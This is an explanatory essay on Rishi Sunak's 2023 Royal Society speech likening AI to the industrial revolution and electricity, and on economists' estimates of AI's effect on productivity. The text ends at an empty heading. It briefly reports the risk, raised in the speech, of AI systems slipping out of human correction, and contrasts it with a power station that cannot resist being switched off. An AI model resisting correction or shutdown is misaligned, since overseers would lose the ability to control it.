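# Rishi Sunak's 2023 Royal Society speech comparing AI to the industrial revolution and electricity

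## What Sunak said at the Royal Society

On 26 October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, gave a speech on artificial intelligence (AI) at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, in London. He used it to set out what he wanted from the AI Safety Summit, which his government would open six days later at Bletchley Park. Alongside the speech, the government released three papers on the risks of the most advanced AI systems. Its press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, presented the papers as material for the summit's discussions.

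Near the start of *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that technologies like AI would bring "a transformation as far-reaching" as the industrial revolution, electricity or the internet. This is a claim about economic history as much as about AI, and economists have terms for such claims.

### The economists' terms

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, gave the steam engine and the electric motor as likely past examples, and semiconductors and computers as candidates in their own day. When such a technology improves, research in the industries that use it becomes more productive. A better chip, for example, makes it easier for a carmaker or a hospital to invent something of its own. But the technology's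 makers and users find it hard to forecast each other's progress, and Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argued that if they only buy and sell at arm's length, both will innovate "too little, too late".

Andrew Bailey, in *Can AI make Cutlery?*, a speech he gave in Sheffield as Governor of the Bank of England, drew the boundary with a local example. Manufacturers of all sorts used cheap steel, but steel is a product, so he didn't count it. He did count the steam engine, the internal combustion engine, chemistry, electricity, and information processing with the internet. Two of Sunak's precedents are on that list. The industrial revolution is a period of history, and gets in by way of steam. (Economists often shorten the phrase to GPT. The letters in ChatGPT stand for something else, "generative pre-trained transformer".)

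Sunak's economic case rested on productivity. Raising it, he said, was the only long-run route to growth and better living standards, and AI "can be that answer". British politicians had reason to want one. By Bailey's figures, productivity added 2.4 percentage points a year to the growth of what the economy could produce in the years before the financial crisis of 2008, and only 0.4 in the roughly fifteen years since. (A percentage point is the unit for differences between rates: growth that goes from 1% to 2% a year has risen by one percentage point.)

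Labour productivity, the measure most headlines report, is output per hour worked. *How the ONS measures productivity* (Heys, 2026) describes how the Office for National Statistics (ONS) calculates it for Britain. The ONS gives the example of a bakery where a baker works eight hours a day and a sales assistant seven. They make 600 loaves, so labour productivity is 600 divided by 15, or 40 loaves an hour. The bakery then hires a second baker and a second assistant and runs two shifts with the same oven. It now makes 1,200 loaves in 27 hours of work, which raises labour productivity to 44.4 loaves an hour.

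Total factor productivity, which the ONS calls multi-factor productivity, is the part of output growth that neither more labour nor more capital (buildings, machines, software) explains:

growth in total factor productivity = growth in output − (labour's share of costs × growth in labour) − (capital's share of costs × growth in capital)

The bakery's output doubles, which the ONS records as growth of 69.3% because it works in logarithms. Extra labour explains 27.9 points of this and heavier use of capital 17.7, which leaves 23.7. Economists usually use this remainder to measure technical progress, and the ONS notes that it is often called "technology". That name is loose, because nobody at the bakery invented anything and they only kept the oven going for longer.

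### The speech in order

Sunak began by saying that the "easy speech", and the one he really wanted to give, would have been about AI's opportunities. He gave an example from his visit that morning to Moorfields Eye Hospital, where staff were using AI to build a model that could use a single picture of a patient's eyes to diagnose blindness and predict strokes or Parkinson's disease. He then compared AI to the three earlier waves of technology. Like them, he said, it would bring "new opportunities for economic growth" and the chance to solve old problems, but also "new dangers and new fears", and the responsible thing was to talk about those. He returned to this contrast between the right thing and the easy thing when he defended inviting China to the summit, and again near the end of the speech.

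Sunak warned that AI could help people build chemical or biological weapons, and that terrorists could use it to do more damage. Criminals could use it for cyber-attacks, disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse. Finally, in "the most unlikely but extreme cases", people could lose the ability to correct or stop AI systems. Sunak linked this risk to "super intelligence", meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, and quoted a statement that hundreds of AI experts had made earlier that year: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The experts had put that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

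Straight afterwards he told people not to lose sleep over it "right now". The reasoning is much like that for buying insurance, in that an improbable danger can still deserve attention if the harm would be great enough. The developers of the technology were also giving the warning themselves. Sunak didn't say how improbable the danger was, and his officials were vague too. The UK Government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), a paper from the Government Office for Science, found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat and added that many experts saw one as "highly unlikely". The UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, which drew on intelligence assessments, uses the same two words for a probability of 10–20%. It is unclear whether the experts meant a probability that high.

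Sunak promised "peace of mind" three times in the speech. Officials also had an economic reason to want a calm public. They warned in the intelligence-based paper that disproportionate anxiety could keep people from adopting AI and so from gaining some of its benefits. The UK Government's main discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, called a loss of trust in the technology "the overarching risk".

Sunak's three-part plan began with safety testing. He said that only the companies building AI models were testing them, and that they should not be "marking their own homework", especially while racing each other. He said the answer was "not to rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet understand. The government would learn to test the models itself, and had already put £100 million into a taskforce. The Royal Society (2023) later noted in a post on the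 summit that Sunak used the speech to announce the first national AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the next government, under Keir Starmer, renamed it the AI Security Institute to mark a focus on threats such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime.

Sunak then turned to the summit, where he hoped for the first international statement on AI's risks and an expert panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The last part of his plan was to spread AI's benefits. He promised almost a billion pounds for a supercomputer, £2.5 billion for quantum computing and a further £100 million for AI in the treatment of incurable diseases. His best example of productivity was preparing bundles of documents for benefits tribunals. A week's work used to yield about 11 bundles, and with AI the same job took less than an hour. That is a large saving on one task, but it is weak evidence of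 how AI would affect output per hour across the whole economy, which he had promised to raise.

### What the comparison does

Sunak's comparison with electricity and the internet makes AI's benefits look familiar. Everyone in the room used both every day and knew roughly how they had turned out, so he could draw on that confidence to promote gains from AI that mostly hadn't arrived yet.

The comparison also makes danger seem ordinary. If every wave of technology brought dangers and people came through them better off, then new dangers are a normal part of progress and no reason to stop. This may be right, but Sunak didn't name any dangers that came with steam, electricity or the internet, so he gave his listeners no examples with which to test the comparison.

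The comparison holds up reasonably well for crime. Fraud and disinformation were on the internet long before generative AI, and the UK Government's intelligence-based paper judged that up to 2025 the technology was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create new ones. The comparison is weaker for loss of control, since nobody worried that a power station would resist being switched off. For this risk, Sunak dropped his three precedents and used the experts' comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which governments try to prevent. He didn't explain how the same technology could fit both the comparisons he used for its promise and those he used for its worst case.

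The comparison to electricity can also support a different policy. The UK Government's discussion paper cited researchers who regard the models behind chatbots as a general-purpose technology "similar to electricity". It added that such industries can create systemic risks and sometimes have dedicated regulators, with extensive standards and certification. Sunak used the comparison without mentioning such regulators.

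The speech's plainest omission is job losses. The prepared text mentions work only as a benefit of AI ("new jobs and investment", "the jobs it will create"). Yet lost trades are the best-known harm of the industrial revolution. The Luddites broke machines over them, and, as Bailey recalled, real wages stagnated until the 1840s while productivity grew, a period known as Engels' pause.

Sunak's officials had supplied material on labour market disruption. The discussion paper has a section on it, which names IT, finance and law among the most exposed sectors and points out that 60% of today's job categories did not exist in 1940. The UK Government's paper on future risks has five scenarios for 2030. In one of them, "AI disrupts the workforce", automation in a few sectors raises unemployment and poverty and sets off a public backlash. The scenario is weak evidence that this will happen, because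 it is not a forecast and the officials deliberately left out benign futures. But Sunak had promised not to hide the risks, so he could have mentioned this one.

Reporters asked Sunak about jobs straight away. *Sunak*, McGrath's (2023) report for the Independent, quotes him as saying that AI "doesn't just automate and take people's jobs" and that people should think of it as a "co-pilot". He again compared AI with earlier technologies: "As with all technologies, they change our labour market". He thought they make the economy more prosperous over time, and that good education was the best protection for workers.

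### The other speeches of 2023

Sunak had made a bolder comparison in June, when he opened London Tech Week, an industry conference. In *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) spoke of an opportunity for progress that "could surpass the industrial revolution in both speed and breadth". He had just listed quantum computing, synthetic biology and semiconductors as well as AI, so the comparison wasn't about AI alone. In the same speech he called AI a "general-purpose technology" and set out an early version of the three-part plan. He also told the audience of founders and investors that he wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation, which is slightly at odds with his refusal in October to rush into regulation.

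Oliver Dowden, Sunak's deputy, went further still at the United Nations on 22 September. In *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden's speech to the UN General Assembly*, Dowden (2023) called AI "the biggest transformation the world has known". He compared governments to Edison before the light came on and Tim Berners-Lee before the first email, saying neither man could have foreseen what would follow. (Email is about two decades older than Berners-Lee's web.) He offered no precedent for the dangers. Many people argue, he said, that this technology is "like no other", because its own creators don't know how it works. He quoted the same statement on extinction. He also drew a conclusion that Sunak avoided, that governments had regulated past technologies after the fact but would have to regulate this one as it developed.

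Sunak made fewer historical comparisons after the Royal Society speech. In a newspaper article on 30 October, *Starkest warnings about AI have come from those building it* (Sunak, 2023), he still compared AI to electricity and the internet but dropped the industrial revolution, perhaps only to save space. At Bletchley on 2 November, in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023), he made none of these comparisons. He still said that "every wave of new technology" brings fears and dangers, but now said that safely harnessing AI "could eclipse anything we have ever known".

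Within five months, the government had described the coming change as possibly larger than the industrial revolution, as the largest ever, as about equal to three earlier changes, and as possibly larger than everything. I doubt ministers changed their minds that often. None of them gave a growth rate or a date, and without those, "as far-reaching as" is too vague to disprove.

### The reception

In the Spectator article *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, James Heale (2023) focused mostly on the speech's warnings. He thought the name "Dr Doom" suited Sunak at certain points, following the "Dr Death" nickname one scientist had given him during the Covid pandemic. He contrasted the speech with the boosterism of Boris Johnson, an earlier prime minister. Heale describes the tone fairly but overlooks how much of the speech was about growth, investment and cures.

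Other critics thought the government was worrying about the wrong things. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* quotes several who had spoken at a Royal Society event the day before, so they were objecting to the government's general emphasis, not his speech. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a company that makes generative models, complained that "a small basket of speculative risks" was getting attention at the expense of everyday ones. His firm had an obvious interest in lighter scrutiny of new models. But he also drew a lesson from the internet that Sunak had not, saying it had left the world with one search engine and three or four cloud providers and that AI could concentrate wealth in the same way. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge said that questions about who gains as AI changes the economy were not on the summit's agenda.

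Responding to the speech in the same article, Andrew Pakes of the trade union Prospect said the summit also excluded workers and unions, although employers were already using AI widely. He warned of threats to jobs and of prejudice in recruitment and disciplinary decisions. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) also recorded wide concern about the guest list, but took Sunak's remarks at Bletchley as a sign that he did think AI's effect on work mattered. *AI should be seen as a 'co-pilot'* (Heren, 2023) reported that he conceded there that jobs were "an anxiety that people have" and repeated his line about the co-pilot. He also conceded that binding requirements would "likely be necessary" eventually. Labour had been pressing him on regulation, and in City AM's *Rishi Sunak*, the party's technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, asked for "concrete proposals" on the most powerful models.

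The most useful criticism came from the Institute for Government, a think tank. Gill and Shepley (2023), in *Government*, largely accepted Sunak's caution about domestic rules, because strict British limits on developing AI might only move the work abroad. But they argued that delaying such rules is worthwhile only if the government uses the time to build international agreement or prepare its own population. They wanted work on infrastructure, legal rights, employment and resilience against misinformation. Places with many call centres, for instance, might need both welfare support and retraining. They cited Britain's move away from mining and heavy manufacturing as a precedent, a more recent one than Sunak's industrial revolution.

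## The case that AI's gains will be slow or modest

Electricity took decades to raise growth, so someone can fully accept Sunak's comparison and still expect little from AI for a long time. Bailey made this point in his Sheffield speech of May 2026. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but productivity growth got no meaningful boost until four decades later. Steam took eight decades from James Watt's first engine to make its main contribution to growth, in the middle of the nineteenth century.

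Other economists expect AI to have a smaller effect than electricity or the industrial revolution did. This is different from expecting its gains to be slow, because slow gains can eventually become enormous. But both views predict a disappointing first decade, so having one wouldn't settle which view is right.

### Why steam and electricity took so long

The standard figures for steam come from the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who in 2004 estimated how much it had added to British labour productivity growth. He counted both the increase in steam-powered equipment per worker, including railways and steamships in the later periods, and improvements in the technology itself.

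| Period | Steam's contribution to annual growth in British labour productivity (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.31 |

Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam added almost nothing to growth for the next sixty years. This was partly because a technology's contribution to growth depends on how much of the economy uses it as well as how good it is, and in 1800 few businesses outside mining and textiles had an engine. Watt's engines also burned a lot of coal, and a water wheel was often cheaper. Steam became profitable in most trades only after engineers developed high-pressure engines that used less fuel. Even at its peak, steam added about 0.4 percentage points a year to growth, much less than the term "industrial revolution" suggests.

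The usual account of electricity comes from Paul David's 1990 article on the dynamo and the computer. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. Owners built factories with several floors and packed the machines close to the shaft, regardless of the order the work called for. When they first bought electric motors, many replaced the engine with a single motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but little else.

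The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then lay out the machines in the order of production, in cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the rest. But this meant building a new factory, and the old one usually still worked. David reported that in the United States, electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power around 1900 and only slightly more than half by the early 1920s, when manufacturing productivity took off.

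David was writing for people puzzled that computers had not raised measured productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow had remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The gains appeared in American statistics in the late 1990s.

### From invention to measured growth

Bailey used the example of the steelmaker Henry Bessemer to show how much work can be needed to get from an invention to a market. Bessemer's first trial of his process for cheap steel succeeded, but he had happened to use iron ore without phosphorus, and he had to work out why other ores failed. Then he found that hardly anyone wanted to buy a licence, so he went to Sheffield and made the steel himself, underselling the local firms from 1858. With a general-purpose technology, users in thousands of trades have to go through something similar, each with different technical problems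 to solve.

The experiments cost money before they earn any, and they can make productivity look worse. Suppose a firm of 100 people takes ten of them off their normal work for a year to redesign the business around AI. Statisticians still count all 100 people's hours, but output falls by about a tenth, so measured productivity does too. The redesign may be very valuable, but its value won't appear in the figures until the firm starts to produce more. Bailey suspected that AI is in this experimental phase now.

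Next, a technology needs complementary innovations, such as new products, work methods and skills, before it raises output much. David's single-storey factory is one. Until they arrive, a new technology can even strengthen the old way of working. Bailey recalled that the early innovations of the nineteenth century made Sheffield's traditional craft workshops grow. Finally, statisticians have to measure the result, and they are bad at measuring new things. Bailey gave the example of data, whose usefulness has grown faster than anyone's ability to value it.

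Nobody has to wire a building to use a chatbot, so one large cause of electricity's delay is mostly absent for AI. Bailey also thought AI could help with the later steps, since a system that learns by trial and error might draw up a plan, check it and carry it out with far less time and human effort than Bessemer needed. He pointed out that a new model now lasts only three or four months before another replaces it. But he left open how soon the effects would appear in the productivity figures. He thought wholly new products and activities tend to bring more meaningful gains than automating existing tasks.

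The delay shrank from eighty years for steam to forty for electricity and about twenty-five for computers, counting from the first microprocessor in 1971, but this is weak evidence that AI's delay will be shorter still. There are only three cases, and the pattern depends on the starting dates chosen. Thomas Newcomen had a working steam engine in 1712, long before Watt, and engineers were building electronic computers in the 1940s.

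There is better evidence that people are slow to get the most out of AI. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports an experiment in which over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions. They were randomly assigned to work alone or with one of thirteen AI models, and experts graded the results out of seven. On analytical and writing tasks, people working alone averaged 3.5, while people with AI averaged about 4.3, whether their model was weak or strong. Yet the best models scored above 6 on their own, so the participants had made very good drafts worse. They had added AI to their old way of working, much as early factory owners attached electric motors to their old drive shafts. The result also suggests that firms could avoid the delay by taking the person out of the task, though few would do that quickly where mistakes are expensive.

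### Acemoglu's estimate, input by input

The best-known argument for modest gains, which doesn't depend on delay, comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He circulated it in 2024 and published it as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He used a version of Hulten's theorem, which converts savings on single tasks into a gain for the whole economy. If a task makes up 1% of an economy's costs and becomes a tenth cheaper, the economy gets about 0.1% more output from the same labour and capital. The calculation is the same whether AI helps workers or replaces them. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same framework with newer studies and a wider range of occupations.

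Acemoglu's calculation for the ten years ahead multiplies four numbers:

gain in total factor productivity = share of tasks AI can affect × share of those that are profitable to automate × saving in labour costs × labour's share of the tasks' costs

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007, or 0.7%

That is 0.7% over the decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, explains that Acemoglu then lowered his estimate because the available evidence on savings came mostly from tasks that are relatively easy for AI, and he expected less from work that is complex or depends heavily on context. In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* he defended a figure of 0.5% in ten years as "better than zero", though disappointing.

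The multiplication is sound, but most of the inputs are out of date. The 19.9% comes from a 2023 study in which researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania judged which American job tasks the AI of the time could affect. AI companies now sell agents that work through many steps and use other software, so the share is now higher.

The 23% was a weak choice because it comes from a study of computer vision, which estimated how many of the visual tasks AI could do would be worth automating within ten years. A vision system for one workplace can need a lot of special development, while one language model serves millions of users. Merali dropped this input because running a model costs almost nothing compared with a professional's wages. That probably goes too far the other way, since firms also have to pay for the reorganisation. David's factory owners had cheap electricity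 long before rebuilding was worthwhile.

The 27% saving is an average from early studies of call-centre staff and people doing writing tasks, and later results are much larger. In Merali's experiment, people with AI earned 81% more per minute before bonuses, and each additional year of model progress cut task time by about 8%. Labour's 57% share of costs is the only figure that doesn't depend on how good AI is.

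Merali put his own numbers into Acemoglu's formula. He projected the 8% trend five years ahead, to the middle of the decade, which raised the 81% to 175%, and got a gain of about 20% over ten years. But the formula requires the saving in labour costs, which cannot exceed 100%, and Merali used the 175% increase in output per hour instead. A worker who produces 175% more per hour does each task in 36% of the time, which saves 64% of labour costs. The table repeats the calculation with his results converted into savings, keeping the share of tasks at 19.9% and labour's share at 57% throughout.

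| Version of the sum | Profitable share | Saving in labour costs | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
| Acemoglu, all affected tasks profitable | 100% | 27% | 3.1% |
| Merali's measured result, as a saving | 100% | 45% | 5.1% |
| Merali's projection, as a saving | 100% | 64% | 7.2% |
| Merali's projection, as he used it | 100% | 175% | 19.9% |

A corrected version of the optimistic calculation gives a gain of about 7%, which is a third of Merali's figure and ten times Acemoglu's. More than half of the gap with Acemoglu comes from the profitability input, which has the least evidence behind it. The gain could exceed 7%, because the formula works best for small changes and understates the gain if people buy much more of the work that AI makes cheap.

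One of Merali's findings does support Acemoglu's caution about harder work. On tasks that needed several steps and outside tools, such as building a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the gain from AI was small and could have been due to chance. But his participants had only a plain chatbot with limited access to tools, which Merali warned may understate what AI can do, so the finding is poor evidence about the agents now on sale.

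The more serious objection is that the formula counts only savings on tasks that people already do, while Bailey expected the largest gains from things that nobody does yet. Faster science could matter more than any office task. Gains there may also be modest, by an argument that *Bridging Distant Ideas* credits to the economist Benjamin Jones. If some steps of research are hard to speed up, they become bottlenecks. If a project has five months of analysis and five months of laboratory trials, and AI makes the analysis ten times faster, the project still takes five and a half months. Even instant analysis would only halve the original time. How far this limits AI depends on whether the trials stay slow, which Acemoglu's formula doesn't account for.

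### The official British forecast

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the forecasts behind British budgets, has to estimate AI's effect on productivity whether or not the evidence is good. In its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (November 2025), the central estimate was that AI's contribution to annual productivity growth would rise to 0.2 percentage points after five years. The OBR expected AI to boost productivity less over those years than information and communications technology had before 2008.

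Sunak had said AI could be the answer to weak productivity. According to the OBR's figures at the time, growth in output per hour had fallen from 2.1% a year in 1998–2007 to 0.6% in 2010–2019. A gain of 0.2 percentage points would recover about an eighth of that loss. In the same report, the OBR cut its forecast for medium-term productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0%, even after including the expected gain from AI.

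The OBR was more hopeful about the years after that. According to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025), it thought AI could add as much as 0.8 points within ten years, mostly in the second half of the decade.

The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (October 2026) still estimates that AI will add 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth by the medium term, and calls the scale and timing "highly uncertain". The OBR now expects productivity growth to reach 1.1% in 2031, but the main change since its March forecast is stronger business investment.

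These gains would be fast by the standard of steam, even if the numbers look modest. Steam didn't add 0.2 points a year until 1830–1850, some sixty years after Watt's patent, while the OBR expects AI to reach that rate within about a decade of ChatGPT's release in 2022. A contribution of 0.8 points would be twice steam's highest. The comparison is rough, because Crafts counted investment in steam equipment and the OBR's figure for AI is for total factor productivity. Still, the OBR's forecast gives little support to the view that AI's gains will be delayed by several decades.

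British data can't yet confirm even the 0.2 figure. If AI were raising productivity, the OBR would expect growth to speed up first in the industries that produce AI and later in those that adopt it. Output per worker in information and communication grew by 7.6% a year between late 2024 and mid-2026, up from 5.6% before the pandemic. But growth also rose from 1.1% to 3.2% in hotels and restaurants, where AI is unlikely to be the cause.

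Productivity growth is also hard to measure. In September 2026 the ONS published a new method for counting hours worked, which allows for more annual leave. It raised the estimated growth of output per hour in 2010–2024 from 0.4% to 1.0% a year, a revision three times the size of the effect the OBR expects from AI.

### What economists expect for America

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute and academic partners, is the broadest evidence on economists' views. It covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026. The economists included specialists in AI, specialists in technological change and some of the best-known people in the profession, including Nobel laureates. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for who chose to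 reply.

Each person surveyed estimated how likely several scenarios for AI in 2030 were and predicted what would happen to the American economy. The economists gave a 47% chance to moderate progress, in which AI can do coding tasks that would take a person five days and run research laboratories with some supervision. They gave a 14% chance to rapid progress, in which AI runs a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people.

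Their median forecast for economic growth was nevertheless 2.5% a year, against about 2% in most official and private forecasts. Even if progress turned out to be rapid, they expected only 3.5%, which is a small gain from machines that can do most of what people do for a living. The extra percentage point would still matter, because it would leave the American economy 25% larger in 2050 than it would otherwise be. The country last had a decade of growth above 3.5% in 1992–2001.

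The economists gave written reasons for this. Many pointed to the delays of earlier general-purpose technologies and to sectors where the need for human labour would slow progress. Some thought that power stations, chips and data centres would take too long to build. Others expected an ageing population, falling immigration, trade wars and conflict to offset part of the gain, which could keep growth slow even if AI were powerful. Ignorance of AI doesn't explain the economists' forecasts, since the AI experts gave almost the same combined chance of moderate or rapid progress, 62% to the economists' 61%.

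The 14% is the part of the survey that could most easily become outdated, because it is a guess about the technology and the last answers came in by February 2026. New advances in AI are less likely to date the 3.5%, since the economists had already assumed rapid progress. But they weren't confident in that figure, and their 80% range for growth in 2050 under the rapid scenario ran from 1% to 7% a year.

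Several people doubted that a rich country could sustain economic growth above 10% a year, because none ever has. The historical record is a sensible place to start, but before the nineteenth century the same reasoning would have ruled out sustained growth of 2%.

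## The case that AI will exceed its precedents

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers published "We Must Act Now", a four-sentence statement on AI and the economy. Its organisers were Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Tom Cunningham of METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Sixteen Nobel laureates signed it at the start, and nearly 2,000 people had signed within days, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

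The signatories wrote that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy on a scale "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". Korinek said in the organisers' press release, *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026), that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies "decades to adapt", while AI "may give us only a few years".

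Korinek is on leave at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The signatories also include OpenAI's finance chief, Google DeepMind's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder, as The Standard's *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action* reported. Their companies gain if investors and customers expect AI to be enormous. That can't explain why Acemoglu signed, since he estimates that AI will add less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to productivity growth. He signed because he wants to redirect AI. He called the industry's pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all the intellectual work people do) "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work".

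So the signatories broadly agree that a huge change is possible and worth preparing for, but they don't necessarily expect one. Axios attributed the broad support to the statement's "tight and vague" wording. Even John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution, who mocked the statement, accepted that AI might have big effects. He objected to policymakers steering something they didn't yet understand, and was glad nobody had tried to steer the steam engine.

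The signatories gave no measure of "larger". By the usual estimates, British output per head roughly doubled between 1760 and 1870, or about 0.6% growth a year. Ordinary modern growth of 2% a year doubles output in 35 years, so exceeding the industrial revolution in size is a fairly modest prediction, and the claim is bold because of the speed it predicts.

### Less to build, at a falling price

People who use AI avoid most of the rebuilding that delayed electricity's gains. Each time an AI company releases a better model, its customers can switch to it the same day without replacing any machinery.

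AI still requires new data centres, but one data centre serves millions of users, so there are far fewer sites to build than there were factories to rewire. This advantage is mostly confined to office work, since AI that lays bricks or lifts patients needs a robot on the spot. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in capacity for running AI agents at 4.6-fold in a year. In the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, the president's economists calculated that AI-related investment added to American output at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025, a scale they compared with the railways. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve warned in *What will AI mean for the labour market?* that shortages of electricity or capital could stall this expansion. He cited an estimate that AI investment would require $1 trillion of new debt in five years.

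AI is also getting cheaper very quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that this cost fell 13-fold a year, which means it halved about every three months. The paper compares this with how fast older technologies got cheaper.

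| Technology | How many times faster AI's price falls | Approximate time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|
| AI, at a fixed test score | – | 3 months |
| DNA sequencing | 4 | 13 months |
| Computing | 6 | 19 months |
| Lithium batteries | 18 | 5 years |
| Electricity (century to 1973) | 54 | 15 years |

The comparison isn't quite fair to the older technologies. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) pointed out that the detailed AI data begin only in 2023, while the computing series ends in 2001. The price of a given level of AI performance also falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. A separate analysis, *The Price of Progress* (2025), found a fall of five- to tenfold a year. But even at fivefold, the price would halve about every five months, still much faster than anything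 else in the table.

The effect of this on growth is less clear. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model could do it for 0.04 cents. If a human expert would charge $20 for an answer, o3 had already saved $19.70, and the 725-fold fall since then can save only another 30 cents. Cheaper answers matter more where they make new uses affordable. Asking a thousand questions to find one good idea used to cost $300 and now costs 40 cents. Somebody still has to check the ideas, though, and one reader who replied to Roodman and Bye expected the cost of finished, trustworthy work to fall much more slowly.

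### Many occupations at once

A steam engine could drive a loom but couldn't draft a contract. Computers reached more occupations but mostly took over routine tasks, because a programmer had to write down the rules. Barr explains that AI models learn from examples instead, so they can do work whose rules nobody knows how to write down. Almost every profession includes some of this work.

Breadth affects the size of the gain as well as who feels it. Suppose AI did half of all the work in an economy for free, and the people who used to do it moved to the other half. If the economy needed all its tasks in fixed proportions, output would double, which is about how much British output per head grew between 1760 and 1870. AI could therefore match the industrial revolution without doing everything, but it would have to do much more than the fifth of tasks in Acemoglu's calculation, probably including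 a lot of physical work.

Most published forecasts are far below a doubling. The White House economists collected estimates of how much AI would raise output. Those for America over ten years range from Acemoglu's 0.9–1.6% to 20–45% in a paper from the Bank for International Settlements. The economists put the gain from the whole information technology revolution at about 14%. So some economists expect AI to raise output more than computers did, and sooner, but even the highest of these estimates is below the gain from the industrial revolution.

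All those estimates assume that AI replaces only part of human labour. The economist Robin Hanson calculated in 2001 that if machines could do every human task, the economy would grow by 45% a year, enough to double in under two years. Normally, a firm that keeps buying machines without hiring anyone gains less from each new one. If the machines can also do the workers' jobs, those gains need not shrink, and the economy can keep turning its output into more machines, which produce more output. The White House economists excluded this case from their analysis. Hanson's figure is far higher than the 3.5% growth that economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected under rapid progress, though their scenario did not have machines doing everything.

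### AI that speeds up research

The best reason to think that AI's effect could last is faster research. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, asked whether generative AI is an "invention in the method of invention", meaning one that makes research and development more efficient. The microscope is one example, and Barr gives another, the personal computer, which was also a general-purpose technology.

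An ordinary invention raises growth only while it spreads. Suppose a new tool makes every worker 10% more productive and takes ten years to reach them all. Annual growth is about one percentage point higher for those ten years, then returns to its old rate. Suppose instead that a research tool raises growth from 1.0% to 1.2% a year because useful ideas arrive faster. Adding the same 10% would take about fifty years, but the gains would continue after that, provided ideas don't become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

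Baily and colleagues found that generative AI can help researchers sharpen imperfect images and fill gaps in data, analyse large bodies of text, replace some experiments with simulations, and draft papers and grant applications. They called the evidence "suggestive", which is about right. Patents related to AI rose by half after 2018, but they mostly reflect research on AI rather than research that uses it. From 2023, about 60 listed companies a quarter mentioned AI on their conference calls in connection with research. Some may have done so to please investors, and the number of mentions doesn't measure discoveries.

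They did expect a noteworthy gain in productivity, but thought the plausible range was wide. One reason for their caution was that earlier digital technologies, including older forms of AI, already account for part of recent productivity growth, and their contribution may be fading. Generative AI would have to replace that contribution before it could raise growth.

The argument is most dramatic when applied to AI research, which AI itself could speed up. If a team needs twelve months to build a model that doubles the speed of its research, the next doubling would take six months and the one after that three, so any number of doublings would fit within two years. Nothing comparable happened with steam, although steam engines did pump water out of the coal mines that fuelled them. But Benjamin Jones's point about bottlenecks applies here too. If each round also needs three months of training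 and testing that AI can't shorten, progress will still be very fast, but it will stop accelerating.

In November 2026, the research institute Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. This is evidence against a fully automated research team today, but it doesn't rule out a large speed-up for human researchers, who can use a model for what it does well and do the rest themselves.

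### Sunak's change of emphasis

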